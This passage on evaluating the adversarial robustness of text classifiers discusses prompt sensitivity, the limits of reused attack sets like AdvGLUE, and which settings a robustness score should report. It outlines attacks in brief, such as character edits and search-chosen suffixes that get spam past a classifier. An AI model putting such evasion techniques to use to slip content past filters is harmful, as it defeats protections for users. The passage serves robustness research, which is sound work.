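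*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how combinations of words affect the models' output. 60% to 80% of the important combinations changed between two prompt templates, even when the answer stayed the same. These changes may be an early sign that an answer is fragile, but they aren't robustness failures in themselves, because robust accuracy depends only on the label.

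### Fixed test sets

Running an attack on every new model takes a lot of computation, so evaluators often reuse a published set of adversarial texts. AdvGLUE, for example, contains texts that had already fooled several models when they were collected. A newer classifier's score on such a set measures only how well it handles texts chosen to fool other models, because no one has searched for texts that fool the newer one.

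A newer model might do better on the old texts because it is more robust, because it has different weak points, or because it saw the texts and their labels during training. The score alone can't show which. Raina and colleagues' reused texts are indirect evidence for the explanation that weak points differ, since they made DDi-AT look more robust than it was, even though both classifiers were versions of DeBERTa trained on the same reviews.

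Edits chosen without a search are an even weaker test. In the teaching study *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) applied a short, fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, substituting some characters and adding extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. None of the messages got past a DistilBERT spam classifier. In the same study, gradient attacks cut an image classifier's accuracy from 98.6% to as little as 0.4%. Hummel and colleagues searched for harmful changes to the images but not to the texts, so their experiments can't support their conclusion that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text. When Howe and colleagues used a search to choose text to add to the end of spam messages, ten tokens were often enough to get past a classifier.

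An old test set can still reveal real errors in a new model if the model mislabels valid texts from the set. To find out whether a high score comes from exposure to the published texts, an evaluator could make fresh texts with the same attack and the same older target models. If the new model scores 85% on the published texts and 70% on equally difficult fresh ones, it has probably seen the published texts or something close to them. To measure the new model's own robustness, the evaluator has to attack that model directly.

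### What a score should state

Anyone who publishes a robustness score should state at least the following:

- The unit of edit: characters, words or tokens, and whether insertions and deletions count.
- The perturbation set, including the source of replacements, the limit on edits, any similarity threshold, and where added text may go.
- The tokeniser, and whether the attacker supplies text or tokens.
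- The attack and its budget: the number of queries or amount of computation, whether it used labels, probabilities or gradients, and how it adapted to the defence. For a certificate, the method and confidence level take the attack's place.
- The validity check: who judged the altered texts, how many they judged, and whether the question was about meaning or the label.
- The uncertainty, from both the sample of texts and repeated training runs.

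A prompted model also needs its exact instruction, and every score needs the accuracy on unaltered text beside it.

A report could give most of this in a few lines. For SAFER on AG News, it could state that accuracy was 94.3% on unaltered text and 31.8% under TextFooler on 1,000 test items, with a 95% sampling interval of 28.9% to 34.7% for the second figure. It would add that the attack replaced up to 30% of the words from lists of at most 50 candidates, kept USE similarity at 0.84 or above, and made at most 50 queries per word. It would also state that the classifier averaged the scores of 100 copies, because accuracy under attack would have been 78.6% with voting. Li and colleagues give all of these settings, but they don't report how many of the altered texts people would accept or how much the score varies between training runs.
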